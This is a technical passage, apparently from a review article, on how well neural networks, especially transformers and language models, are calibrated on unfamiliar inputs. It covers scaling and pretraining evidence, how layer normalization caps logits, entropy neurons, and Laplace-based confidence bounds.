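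Minderer and colleagues also tested the models on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs that have been blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted. Calibration got worse as the corruption became more severe, but more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer than for other families. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated on badly corrupted ones. This supports the pretraining view for corrupted images of familiar objects. ImageNet-C only shows objects from the models' classes, so the test doesn't measure how well calibrated they are on other objects.

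The evidence on CLIP is mixed. Minderer and colleagues considered it well calibrated for its accuracy. But the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) cites later work by LeVine and colleagues that found it miscalibrated when used without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't explain that miscalibration.

### Calibration of base language models

A base model is a language model that has had only pretraining, with no further training to follow instructions. In early work on question answering, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5 and similar models were not well calibrated, despite their high accuracy.

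In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found much better calibration in base models from Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion weights. They labeled each possible answer with a letter and had the model predict a letter. This avoids splitting the probability of one answer among several wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, and the largest model was well calibrated even on sets of questions designed to mislead.

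The 52-billion-weight model's accuracy and calibration got much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last answer option. The model chose this option too rarely, even after 20 worked examples. This matters for unfamiliar inputs because they often fit none of the listed answers. A model can be very good at comparing those answers with each other and still fail to detect that all of them are wrong.

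Kadavath and colleagues also fine-tuned models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia alone, the models' predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on arithmetic, programming and story completion. Most of these errors were underconfident. On story completion, the models predicted a low chance of success for nearly every question. A large fine-tuned transformer can therefore become underconfident on unfamiliar tasks, whereas a ReLU network becomes overconfident far from its training data.

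### Why next-token training can produce calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for why base models are well calibrated. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on a set of two-option questions but is right on only 60% of them. Its NLL is 0.696, and lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce it to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on its confidence, can lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy for the model to learn, though they prove only weaker versions of this assumption.

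To be well calibrated on answers longer than one token, the model must be able to estimate, before it starts writing, roughly how likely it is to give each answer. The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be well calibrated when it answers directly, but may be poorly calibrated when it reasons at length first.

The researchers tested these predictions on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models were well calibrated on trivia, factual questions and mathematics when they answered directly. On mathematics, base models were underconfident when they reasoned before answering. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident, which the theory allows.

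This is strong evidence that pretraining can produce calibration without any Bayesian method. But the theory covers only questions like those in the pretraining data, so the argument extends to unfamiliar inputs only if pretraining included similar ones. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because text on the web often repeats the wrong answer. Calibration also varies between tasks and prompts, as shown by the Qwen3 model that was badly overconfident on Winogrande before any fine-tuning.

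### Does calibration still improve with size?

The calibration of recent base models on ordinary text leaves little room for improvement. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured next-token calibration on web pages collected in August 2026. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.4% and 1.6% for ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and between 0.6% and 1.3% for seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. ECE fell by 0.76 percentage points from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, with nearly all of the drop occurring by 14 billion parameters. Temperature scaling had almost no effect on any model's loss, and more flexible corrections lowered it by less than 0.34%.

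Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between calibration and accuracy, which they used as a proxy for scale, among base models that answered directly. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. The multiple-choice format, which small models may have trouble following, may therefore partly explain why Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size.

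Better calibration doesn't always mean more caution. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studied models that state their confidence in words or numbers. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task, and hardly changed with model size. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards this level. On harder questions, where accuracy is lower, the same stated confidence would make them overconfident.

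Larger models are only slightly better calibrated over long passages. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared base models' average uncertainty per token while writing with their loss per token on human text, using models with up to 72 billion weights. The two would match in a calibrated model, but uncertainty kept rising as the passage grew, because small errors became part of the text that the model had to continue. On encyclopedia articles and stories, the calibration error shrank so slowly with scale that, at a typical rate, a tenfold reduction would take ten billion times as much data. It shrank faster on computer code. The error was at least in the cautious direction, since the models became less certain as their own writing drifted away from human text.

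### More data, a different architecture or a larger model?

Researchers often compare an old, small network trained on little data with a new, large transformer pretrained on a lot. We can't tell from such a comparison which change helped. The table lists comparisons that come closer to changing one thing at a time.

| Source | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and colleagues | Architecture: BiT, a convolutional network, or a vision transformer | Pretraining images; accuracy within one point | AUROC 0.901 for BiT, 0.955 for the transformer |
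| Fort and colleagues | Size of BiT | Pretraining images and type of network | AUROC up from 0.817 to 0.901 with CIFAR-100 as familiar data, down from 0.955 to 0.946 with CIFAR-10 |
| Minderer and colleagues | Pretraining images: 1.3, 12.8 or 300 million | Architecture and size | ECE of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% after temperature scaling |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Size: 0.8 to 52 billion weights | Architecture and amount of text | Better calibration on multiple-choice questions |
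| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Size of Pythia: 14 million to 12 billion weights | Architecture and text | ECE between 0.4% and 1.6% throughout |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Size of BERT | Architecture and text | No smaller drop in accuracy on unfamiliar text |

In the most direct test, the amount of pretraining data had little effect on calibration. The ECE figures in the table are for one BiT model, and a larger one also showed no steady trend (2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36%). Minderer and colleagues also varied the number of pretraining images while keeping the number of training steps constant, and again found no significant effect. Training for longer made the models more accurate but worse calibrated.

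Volume alone doesn't explain detection either. The word vectors used in some of the text classifiers that failed at detection were trained on about 840 billion tokens, while BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the data and the training task may matter more. They found RoBERTa more robust than BERT Large, and one of the main differences between the two is that RoBERTa was pretrained on more data. For images, *In or Out?* found that the best detectors used models pretrained only on ImageNet-21k, a far smaller dataset than CLIP's.

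Architecture made a clear difference for images, although attention may not be the reason. MLP-Mixer has no attention, yet its AUROC on the CIFAR-100 task was 0.953, almost the same as the vision transformer's. Neither model relies on convolutions. All the models compared had extensive pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show whether a vision transformer trained from scratch would have any advantage. Fort and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps these architectures more than it helps BiT. Training recipes also differed between model families, and neither research group isolated the recipes' effect.

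Size has the least consistent effect. It helped on multiple-choice questions and corrupted images, hurt slightly on clean images, and made little difference to next-token calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues point to a fourth factor, how developers decide when to stop training. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers usually care about accuracy and may keep training while the held-out loss gets worse. If this is the main reason base language models are better calibrated than many image classifiers, the advantage could disappear once someone fine-tunes the model for too long.

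### Were the test images in the pretraining data?

A model may score well at detecting outliers because it learned about them in pretraining, not because it is cautious about unfamiliar inputs. Two common outlier sets, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD, take their images from ImageNet-21k, so a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k may have already trained on those exact images with the correct labels.

Web data raises the same problem, because test images may resemble pictures the model saw in pretraining. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared test sets with a public subset of CLIP's pretraining images and concluded that similar pictures in pretraining help CLIP's accuracy on naturally varied photographs. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) recommends testing on specialised images instead, such as tissue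 samples and satellite photographs.

A defender of the pretraining view can answer that pretraining is supposed to help in this way. If a model gives a house number low confidence because it has learned what house numbers look like, the low confidence is still correct. The overlap makes a benchmark misleading only if its outliers are more familiar from pretraining than those users will supply. But this answer assumes that familiarity makes outliers easier to detect.

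In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption. They took models pretrained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet-1k and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-100 or another small dataset. Some of their outliers came from ImageNet's validation and test images, which closely resemble the pretraining data, and others were low-resolution images unlike it.

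The result depended on whether pretraining had used labels. With labels, a small vision transformer had an AUROC of 0.90 on the familiar outliers and 0.74 on one of the unfamiliar sets. The same network pretrained without labels, with the iBOT method, had 0.56 on the familiar outliers, barely better than guessing, and 0.80 on the unfamiliar ones. It was also more accurate on CIFAR-100. Miyai and colleagues explain that pretraining with labels gathers the images of each class into a tight cluster, which tends to stay outside the regions that the new last layer assigns to its own classes. Without labels, the images are more spread out, so some land inside those regions.

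CLIP had the same weakness. This is a serious problem for the claim that broad pretraining makes models cautious, because many inputs from real users will resemble something on the web. Miyai and colleagues detected these outliers much better by measuring distances between features directly, without using the new classifier's boundaries. As with CLIP's class names, the features contained information that the model's confidence did not reflect.

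Fort and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their main vision transformer was pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21k, which includes cats, trucks and other CIFAR-10 subjects, although not the CIFAR-10 images themselves. A version pretrained without labels had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.93 for a version of similar accuracy pretrained with them. Fort and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels. But the released models pretrained without labels were trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k, so a difference in data may also have contributed.

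Two other tests avoid most of the overlap between pretraining data and outliers. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer on bacterial DNA and fine-tuned it to recognise ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. The test outliers were 60 classes discovered after 2016, none of them in the pretraining data. The transformer's AUROC based on the Mahalanobis distance was 0.77, compared with 0.65 for an earlier convolutional network. The two models differed in both pretraining and architecture, so either could have contributed to the gain, but it can't be explained by the transformer having seen the outliers in pretraining. The score is still far below the 0.96 on photographs.

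Ravanbakhsh and colleagues chose recent web pages for the same reason. The pages were probably new to the models, so the results show that good calibration doesn't depend on memorised text. But the pages were ordinary English prose, so they don't test calibration on unfamiliar kinds of text. The researchers also found that separately trained models disagreed with each other more on chess games, chemical formulas, music notation and computer-checked proofs than on web text, which suggests that pretraining had left more uncertainty about those kinds of text.

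*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents a very hard image test. It uses 655 mislabelled pictures from the ImageNet-1k validation set that were confirmed to belong to none of its thousand classes, such as a tropical fish labelled as an electric ray. Because these outliers come from the same source as the familiar images, a detector can't rely on differences in style or resolution. With the best of 21 detection methods for each model, FPR95 was 80.2% for a network trained only on ImageNet-1k. For DINOv3-7B, a 7-billion-weight transformer pretrained on about 1.7 billion images, it was 64.4%, which means about 420 of the 655 outliers were still accepted as familiar. The people who originally checked ImageNet had also missed the 655 pictures, more than half of which show a close relative of a real class, such as a different breed of dog.

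## Does the ReLU scaling argument apply to transformers?

The proof that a ReLU network becomes certain along a ray assumes that the input can be multiplied by any number, that the network consists of finitely many affine pieces, and that no piece gives two classes the same slope. A typical transformer doesn't meet the first two conditions, because text can't be multiplied by a number and layer normalization keeps the features from growing. The theorem therefore doesn't carry over, which removes one reason to expect extreme confidence far from the data but isn't by itself a reason to expect caution.

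### Inputs that nobody can scale

A language model reads a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and such a sequence can't be multiplied by ever larger numbers, as the ReLU scaling argument requires. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads at most 1,024 of them at a time, so its number of possible inputs is huge but finite. One of those inputs produces the highest confidence, and even that is below 1, because softmax never turns finite logits into a probability of exactly 1.

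A researcher with access to the model could still multiply the embeddings, the vectors that tokens start with, by a factor δ. BERT normalizes these vectors before its first layer, which cancels the scaling almost completely. Most newer language models are "pre-norm", meaning each step normalizes a copy of the token's vector and adds its update to the original. The first attention step then computes the same update as before but adds it to a vector δ times as long. As δ grows, the updates from every layer become negligible compared with the scaled embedding. The final normalized vector approaches the normalized embedding of the last token, so the rest of the text eventually stops affecting the output, and the model's confidence approaches the value that this embedding alone produces.

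### Which component breaks the argument

Attention and smooth units such as GELU aren't piecewise affine, so they violate the theorem's second condition, but in a transformer without normalization they wouldn't keep the logits from growing. An attention score is the dot product of two vectors, each computed from the input, so multiplying the input by δ multiplies the score by about δ². As δ grows, the token with the highest score takes nearly all the weight, and the attention term becomes a vector computed from that token, which grows in proportion to δ. GELU is nearly identical to ReLU for large inputs. The logits would therefore grow roughly linearly with δ, and confidence would usually still tend to 1.

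*Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves that the output of a transformer without normalization can grow at most in proportion to the size of its input. This limit allows the same growth as in a ReLU network.

The normalization just before the output matrix stops this growth by putting a fixed limit on the logits. Normalization inside the layers isn't enough. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) point out in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* that the residual stream can carry the scale of the input past every internal normalization, because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it.

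### A ceiling on the gap between logits

Let d be the width of the model, the number of entries in each token's vector. After layer normalization, the squares of these entries average 1, or slightly less because the formula includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The squares therefore add up to at most d, so the normalized vector h has a length of at most √d, whatever the input.

The lead of class 1 over class 2 is the product of h and the difference between the two classes' output weights, plus a constant. A product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so

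gap ≤ √d · ‖w₁ − w₂‖ + constants

Learned multipliers in the normalization rescale the entries of w₁ − w₂, and learned offsets add to the constants. Naim and colleagues prove more generally that any continuous function of the vector produced by the final normalization has a bounded output. This also holds for RMSNorm.

With a width of 768, as in BERT-base, √d is 27.7. If the weight difference has a length of 0.5 and the constants are zero, the logit gap can't exceed 13.9, which allows a confidence of up to 0.999999 for two classes. Confidence therefore can't converge to 1 as it does in the theorem, but 0.999999 on an unfamiliar input is just as harmful. Wider models allow a larger gap for a weight difference of the same length. At a width of 4,096, √d is 64 and the largest gap is 32.

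To reach the ceiling, h must point exactly along the weight difference. If the entries of h were unrelated to the weight difference, the gap would typically be about 0.5 in either direction, which gives a confidence of about 0.62. Whether a transformer is overconfident on an unfamiliar input therefore depends on the direction of that input's features. Training aligns the features of familiar inputs with the right class, but those of an unfamiliar input may align with some class by accident.

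### Bounded outputs can still be badly wrong

Naim and colleagues studied transformers that take numbers as inputs, so the inputs can be scaled. Each prompt gave pairs of x and g(x) for a polynomial g, followed by a new x, and the model had to predict g(x). They trained small models, with 12 layers and a width of 256, from scratch on polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1.

On new straight lines of that kind, the average squared error was 0.000009. When the researchers drew the coefficients from a range ten times as wide, the error rose to 27, while ordinary least squares stayed exact. The model's predictions had levelled off at fixed values. An earlier paper, *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024), found such limits at about ±13.7 for one model and ±12 for a smaller one. It attributed them to the largest and smallest values in the training data, whereas Naim and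 colleagues say a limit exists because of the final normalization.

They tested this explanation by training another model without the final normalization. Its outputs had no fixed limit, but its error on the wider range was 36, slightly worse than with normalization. So normalization had not been cutting off the outputs of an otherwise correct rule. The experiment concerns predicted numbers rather than class probabilities, but it illustrates that the ceiling limits how extreme an output can be without making that output appropriate.

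### Scaling the pixels of a vision transformer

Images are closer to the original theorem's setting, because we can at least imagine pixels of any brightness. A standard vision transformer multiplies the pixels of each patch p by a matrix E and adds a vector a for the patch's position. It also has a "class token", which starts from the same learned vector for every image. The classifier uses only that token's final vector. Suppose the model is pre-norm and we multiply all the pixels by δ.

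Each patch then starts as δEp + a. Normalization removes the common factor δ, and the position vector matters less and less. For example, if Ep is (1, 2, 3, 6) and a is (1, −1, 0, 0), the normalized vector changes as follows:

| Scale δ | Normalized patch vector |
|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.53, −1.07, 0, 1.60) |
| 10 | (−1.02, −0.59, 0, 1.61) |
| 100 | (−1.06, −0.54, 0, 1.60) |
| Limit | (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60) |

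Each layer adds an update to the patch vectors, but it computes the update from normalized vectors, so the update can't exceed a fixed size. As δ grows, the updates become negligible next to δEp, so the normalized patch vector approaches the same limit in every layer, apart from that layer's learned constants.

The class token contains no pixels, so its starting vector doesn't grow. Each layer adds an update that depends on the class token's own vector and on the normalized patches, all of which converge. The class token's final vector and the logits must therefore converge too. Confidence along the ray tends to a value below 1 that depends on the starting image.

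The limiting confidence reflects little of what the picture shows. In the limit, each patch has lost its position and everything it picked up from other patches. Shuffling the patches before scaling the pixels would therefore give the same limiting confidence, provided no patch is completely blank. Nothing in the derivation forces this confidence to be low, although the final normalization caps it.

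A class token would stay bounded even without the final normalization, because it never carries the pixels' scale. Some vision transformers instead average the patch vectors at the end. Those vectors grow with δ, so these models need the final normalization to keep the output bounded.

Many convolutional networks use batch normalization instead. During training, it rescales each unit's output using the mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples, but at test time it uses stored values. With a stored mean of 0 and standard deviation of 5, it turns an output of 10 into 2 and an output of 1,000 into 200. Because this rescaling is a fixed affine operation, a ReLU network with batch normalization is still piecewise affine at test time, and the original theorem applies in full. Normalization can limit growth along a ray only if the divisor depends on the input, as it does in layer normalization.

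### The theorem about a single layer normalization

The ceiling above depends on where the normalization is. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne prove that a single layer normalization anywhere in the network is enough to guarantee a ceiling, but only under strong assumptions about training.

They study the limit of infinitely wide networks, where training by gradient descent becomes equivalent to a kernel method. The kernel Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of the output's gradients at x and x′ with respect to the weights. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the prediction at x. After training, the prediction at x, averaged over random starting weights, is

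Θ(x, X) · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ · y

where X holds the training inputs and y their labels. The last two factors are fixed once training ends, so only Θ(x, X) can grow as x moves away.

In a fully connected ReLU network without normalization, the kernel grows as the input moves far from the data, and for some training sets the predictions grow without limit. A layer normalization keeps Θ(x, x) below some constant C for every x. Θ(x, x′) therefore can't exceed C either, so for any finite training set, the prediction is bounded at any distance from the data.

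The proof assumes that gradient descent on squared error runs until it converges, and that the kernel distinguishes all the training points. Ziomek and colleagues extend it to GELU and other common units, and to other architectures that begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalization. A pre-norm transformer doesn't fit that description, because its residual stream bypasses the first normalization. Classifiers also usually train on NLL rather than squared error. If a classifier can separate its training data perfectly, it can keep lowering its NLL by enlarging its weights, so training never converges to a finite solution.

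Small finite networks behaved as the theorem predicts. The researchers trained networks with two layers of 128 units on a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the data, the predictions continued in straight lines without normalization but levelled off with a layer normalization in any position. In a more realistic test, the networks predicted a structural property of proteins after training only on those with small surface areas. Networks with and without layer normalization did about equally well on small proteins, but on larger ones they explained about 50% of the variance with it and 31% without it.

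Levelling off was more accurate for those proteins, but Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that it would be a mistake for data that follow a straight line. Like Naim and colleagues, they studied predicted numbers and didn't measure confidence.

They also prove that the bound disappears if we ignore how training reached its solution. For some networks with layer normalization, the weights that minimise the training loss include settings with arbitrarily large outputs. A final normalization still gives each set of weights a finite output ceiling, but many sets can fit the training data equally well, and no single limit holds for all of them. A guarantee that covers every well-fitted model must therefore include a condition on the size of the weights.

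### Neurons that lower confidence through normalization

Language models also use the final normalization to adjust their confidence from token to token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) identified "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which change how spread out the predicted probabilities are. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how these neurons do this in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

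GPT-2 Small's output matrix turns a vector with 768 entries into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions of that vector barely affect the result. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. They have little direct effect on the logits, but they make the vector longer, so the normalization divides every entry by a larger number. This shrinks all the logits together, much as a higher temperature would.

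Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 30, and the gap between the top two logits is 5. If an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 40, the total length rises from 30 to 50. After normalization, the part that affects the logits is 60% as large as it would be without the neuron, so the gap falls from 5 to 3. With only two candidate tokens, confidence would fall from 0.993 to 0.953, but the predicted token would stay the same.

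Stolfo and colleagues checked this by holding a neuron's output at its average value, with and without letting the normalization respond. Preventing the response removed much of the effect on the loss for entropy neurons but made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B.

One of these neurons counteracts the high confidence that repetition produces. The researchers repeated 100 tokens of web text so that GPT-2 Small could predict the second half by copying the first. The model rightly became much more confident in the second half. When they limited the neuron to its average output from the first half, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to another 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

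### What happens when researchers remove the normalization

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced each layer normalization in GPT-2 models with a version that divides by a fixed number, the average standard deviation at the time of the replacement. They replaced one normalization at a time and trained the model further in between. The resulting transformer's normalization is affine, like batch normalization at test time.

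On ordinary text, the models did almost as well as before, but they became more confident. For GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53 and ECE rose from about 1.9% to 3.4%. The main entropy neurons no longer had any effect, but Baroni and colleagues think the increase in overconfidence is too large for this alone to explain.

The most striking result came from GPT-2 XL on The Pile, a varied collection of text. The table gives the average loss per token. The filtered version leaves out sequences containing tokens, such as certain control characters, that never occur in the web text used for further training.

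| GPT-2 XL | The Pile | The Pile, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.44 | 2.37 |
| Further training, normalization kept | 2.47 | 2.38 |
| Further training, normalization removed | 130.22 | 2.40 |

A tiny share of the text caused the average loss of 130. The range covering 99.9% of the losses was similar in the original model and the one without normalization. To raise the average that much, the remaining 0.1% of losses must have averaged more than 100,000. With the final normalization in place, GPT-2 XL's feature vectors have a length of at most 40 before any learned multipliers, so a loss that large would require output weight vectors thousands of units apart.

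This explosion is the closest thing in a language model to the runaway logits of the ReLU theorem, and it appeared on unfamiliar tokens after normalization was removed. The researchers did not establish exactly how it happened in those sequences, and the smaller GPT-2 models without normalization did not show it. But the comparison with the middle row shows that the further training alone did not cause it.

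However, the original model's 99.9% range extended to a loss of 43, which means that it sometimes gave the correct token a probability of around 10⁻¹⁹. The ceiling on GPT-2's logits is therefore high enough to allow extreme overconfidence.

Some newer designs replace layer normalization with a fixed function of each entry, such as tanh, whose output is also bounded. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) found that bounded functions worked better than unbounded ones, and that training failed with functions that grow too fast. Training did succeed with some slowly growing functions, such as the inverse hyperbolic sine. If a model used one of these just before its output matrix, scaling its input by δ would make the logits grow in proportion to the logarithm of δ. Confidence would then tend to 1 again, but much more slowly than in a ReLU network.

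### Predictions that drift towards the label average

If the scaling argument doesn't predict how transformers behave on unfamiliar inputs, we need experiments to find out. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. For a classifier, that constant is close to the frequency of each label in the training data, which is the best prediction possible without using the input.

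They tested eight datasets, mostly with convolutional image networks. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the two were indistinguishable, and 1 meant the classifier separated them perfectly. They then measured how far the network's predictions were from the label frequencies. This distance tended to be smaller for more unfamiliar test sets.

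In Kang and colleagues' explanation, training shapes each weight matrix to respond strongly to a small set of directions, which the features of familiar inputs mostly follow. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so they shrink further at each layer. Eventually the constants added at each layer dominate the output, and these constants alone produce something close to the label frequencies. Kang and colleagues measured the shrinking in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found similar trends in small networks with layer normalization.

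This doesn't contradict the ReLU theorem. The paper's theory limits inputs to a length of at most 1, so they become unfamiliar by changing direction rather than by growing. Rotating a digit can shrink its features, while multiplying its pixel values by 1,000 makes them far larger. The drift can also stop well short of the average, as it did when Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified house numbers.

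The only transformer in these experiments was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which predicted the ratings of Amazon reviews. Its predictions were closer to the label frequencies on reviews by new users than on familiar data. But to make the shift in the data larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the model had misclassified. The result is therefore weak evidence about transformers, because models are usually less confident on inputs they get wrong, and misclassified reviews by familiar users would probably have shown part of the same effect.

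The mechanism also has to work a little differently in a transformer, because a final normalization restores the length of shrunken features, so short features alone can't make the logits small. The logits can still shrink if the features point in directions that the output matrix maps close to zero, which is how entropy neurons shrink them. Stolfo and colleagues found a related pattern in Pythia, a family of open language models. The less certain the model was, the closer its predictions came to each token's overall frequency in the training data, and certain neurons in the last layer helped control this.

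Even a complete return to the average isn't always cautious. If 90% of the training labels belong to one class, a network that returns to the label average predicts that class with 0.9 confidence. An ordinary classifier also can't abstain. Kang and colleagues therefore trained networks to predict the reward for each choice, with 1 point for naming the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is −3.5, so a network that returns to the average will abstain. These networks abstained more often as images became less familiar, and they earned higher rewards than ordinary classifiers on unfamiliar images.

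There were exceptions. When the researchers altered MNIST digits to make a classifier fail, the features became larger instead of smaller, and the predictions moved away from the label average. When they blurred photographs of people, a network's age estimates drifted towards the average, but when they added speckled noise, the estimates rose instead, possibly because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus contain more of whatever the network responds to, and people can find such inputs by searching for them.

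### What "far" means for text

We can measure an image's distance from the training data by comparing pixel values, although this distance often has little to do with the image's content. Text has no equally obvious measure of distance. A text can be unfamiliar because of its subject or style, its length, or strange sequences of tokens, and the evidence about models' confidence differs between these cases.

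Most of the evidence concerns changes in subject and style. Hendrycks and colleagues found overlapping confidence scores, and Kadavath and colleagues found underconfidence on new kinds of task. Neither result resembles the near-certainty of a ReLU network far along a ray, and both depend heavily on which texts the researchers chose.

Removing sequences with tokens missing from the web text lowered the original GPT-2 XL model's average loss only from 2.44 to 2.37, so these sequences did not cause a general breakdown while the normalization was in place. Because this comparison covers only tokens that happened to occur in a text collection, it provides little evidence about strings that an attacker has designed to produce high confidence.

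Length is the one respect in which text can keep growing, at least in theory, and it affects attention in the opposite way from scale. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that, with a finite vocabulary, attention must spread out as the input gets longer. The attention scores then lie within a fixed range. If the range is R and there are n tokens, no single token can have a weight above

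1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−R))

With a range of 5, one token among 16 can take up to 91% of the attention, but one among 10,000 can take at most 1.5%. In Naim and colleagues' tests with numerical prompts, however, first-layer attention concentrated on the equivalent of about two tokens as the new x moved far outside its training range.

Spreading attention over many tokens can make a model miss the one that matters. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), an attention temperature tuned for tables of 8 cards failed from 48 cards onwards, while one that fell as the number of competing pairs grew gave correct answers at every size tested, up to 364 cards. These results measure accuracy, not whether the model's confidence falls when its attention spreads out. An attention term that averages over thousands of tokens may vary little from one long text to another, but the resulting prediction could have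 high or low confidence.

A long text can make a model unresponsive to whatever follows it. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) present an algorithm that can prove this for a particular trained model and opening string. It computes an upper limit on how far any added text, up to a given length, could move each logit. If that limit is less than half the top token's lead over the runner-up, no such addition can change the prediction. They also prove that the output approaches a fixed result as the opening string is repeated many times.

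In that state, added text can reduce the top token's lead but never eliminate it, however unfamiliar the text is. Stambler and colleagues demonstrated their method only on a single-layer transformer, with opening strings of up to 500 tokens and added text limited to rearrangements of a given set of tokens. Their bounds are too loose to prove anything useful about deeper models.

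## Which guarantees survive when features are bounded?

The normalization before a transformer's output matrix limits the length of its features, so its logits can't grow without bound. This also affects the fixes designed for ReLU networks, because several of their proofs rely on features that keep growing. The theorems below come from the papers named with them. The calculations that apply them to normalized features are derived here from the published formulas, unless a paper is named.

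### A Gaussian over the last layer

The ceiling on confidence that Kristiadi and colleagues proved for a Gaussian over the last layer comes from the mean logit m and its standard deviation √v growing at the same rate. With normalized features, neither of them keeps growing. If the model has width d, the features φ have a length of at most √d (before any learned multipliers), and

v = φᵀΣφ ≤ λ_max‖φ‖² ≤ λ_max·d

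where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the weight covariance Σ. The method can therefore add only a limited amount of doubt, however unfamiliar the input.

Suppose the mean logit is 6. The probit formula gives a confidence of 0.998 with no variance, 0.977 with a variance of 4, and 0.72 with a variance of 100. The theorem doesn't determine the variance, which depends on the covariance Σ. In a Laplace approximation with prior precision λ, no eigenvalue of Σ exceeds 1/λ. At a width of 768, a λ of 7.7 allows a variance of up to about 100. A λ of 1,000 allows at most 0.77, and the confidence then can't fall below 0.995.

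The theorem's ceiling on confidence, σ(‖μ‖/√((π/8)λ_min)), still holds for normalized features, because the inequalities behind it apply to feature vectors of any length. But normalization alone already gives the plain transformer a ceiling of σ(√d·‖μ‖). The theorem gives a lower ceiling only if the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is above 8/(πd), or 0.0033 at a width of 768.

### A separate temperature for each input

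The probit formula divides the logit by

T(x) = √(1 + (π/8)·v(x))

This is temperature scaling with a temperature that depends on the input. A variance of 4 gives a temperature of 1.6, and a variance of 100 gives 6.3. Lu, Ie and Sha describe the formula this way and extend it to several classes in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (2020). In their simplest version, each class has its own temperature, set by the variance of its logit. They also tuned an ordinary global temperature on held-out data.

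If every input had the same variance, the probit formula would be identical to temperature scaling, so any advantage over a well-chosen temperature has to come from differences in variance between inputs. These differences have a limited effect because the temperature grows no faster than the square root of the variance. Doubling the variance raises the temperature by at most 41%. Suppose familiar inputs have a variance of 7.6, which gives a temperature of 2 and turns a logit of 6 into a confidence of 0.95. An unfamiliar input with the same logit and twice the variance would still have a confidence of 0.91. Lowering it to 0.72 would take 13 times the variance of the familiar inputs.

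With two classes, a single temperature can't change how inputs rank by confidence, so it can't improve AUROC. On the scaled noise in Kristiadi and colleagues' two-class CIFAR-10 test, AUROC was 11.3% both with and without temperature scaling, and 99.5% with last-layer Laplace. The features in that network could grow, so Laplace could give the logits for noise inputs a huge variance.

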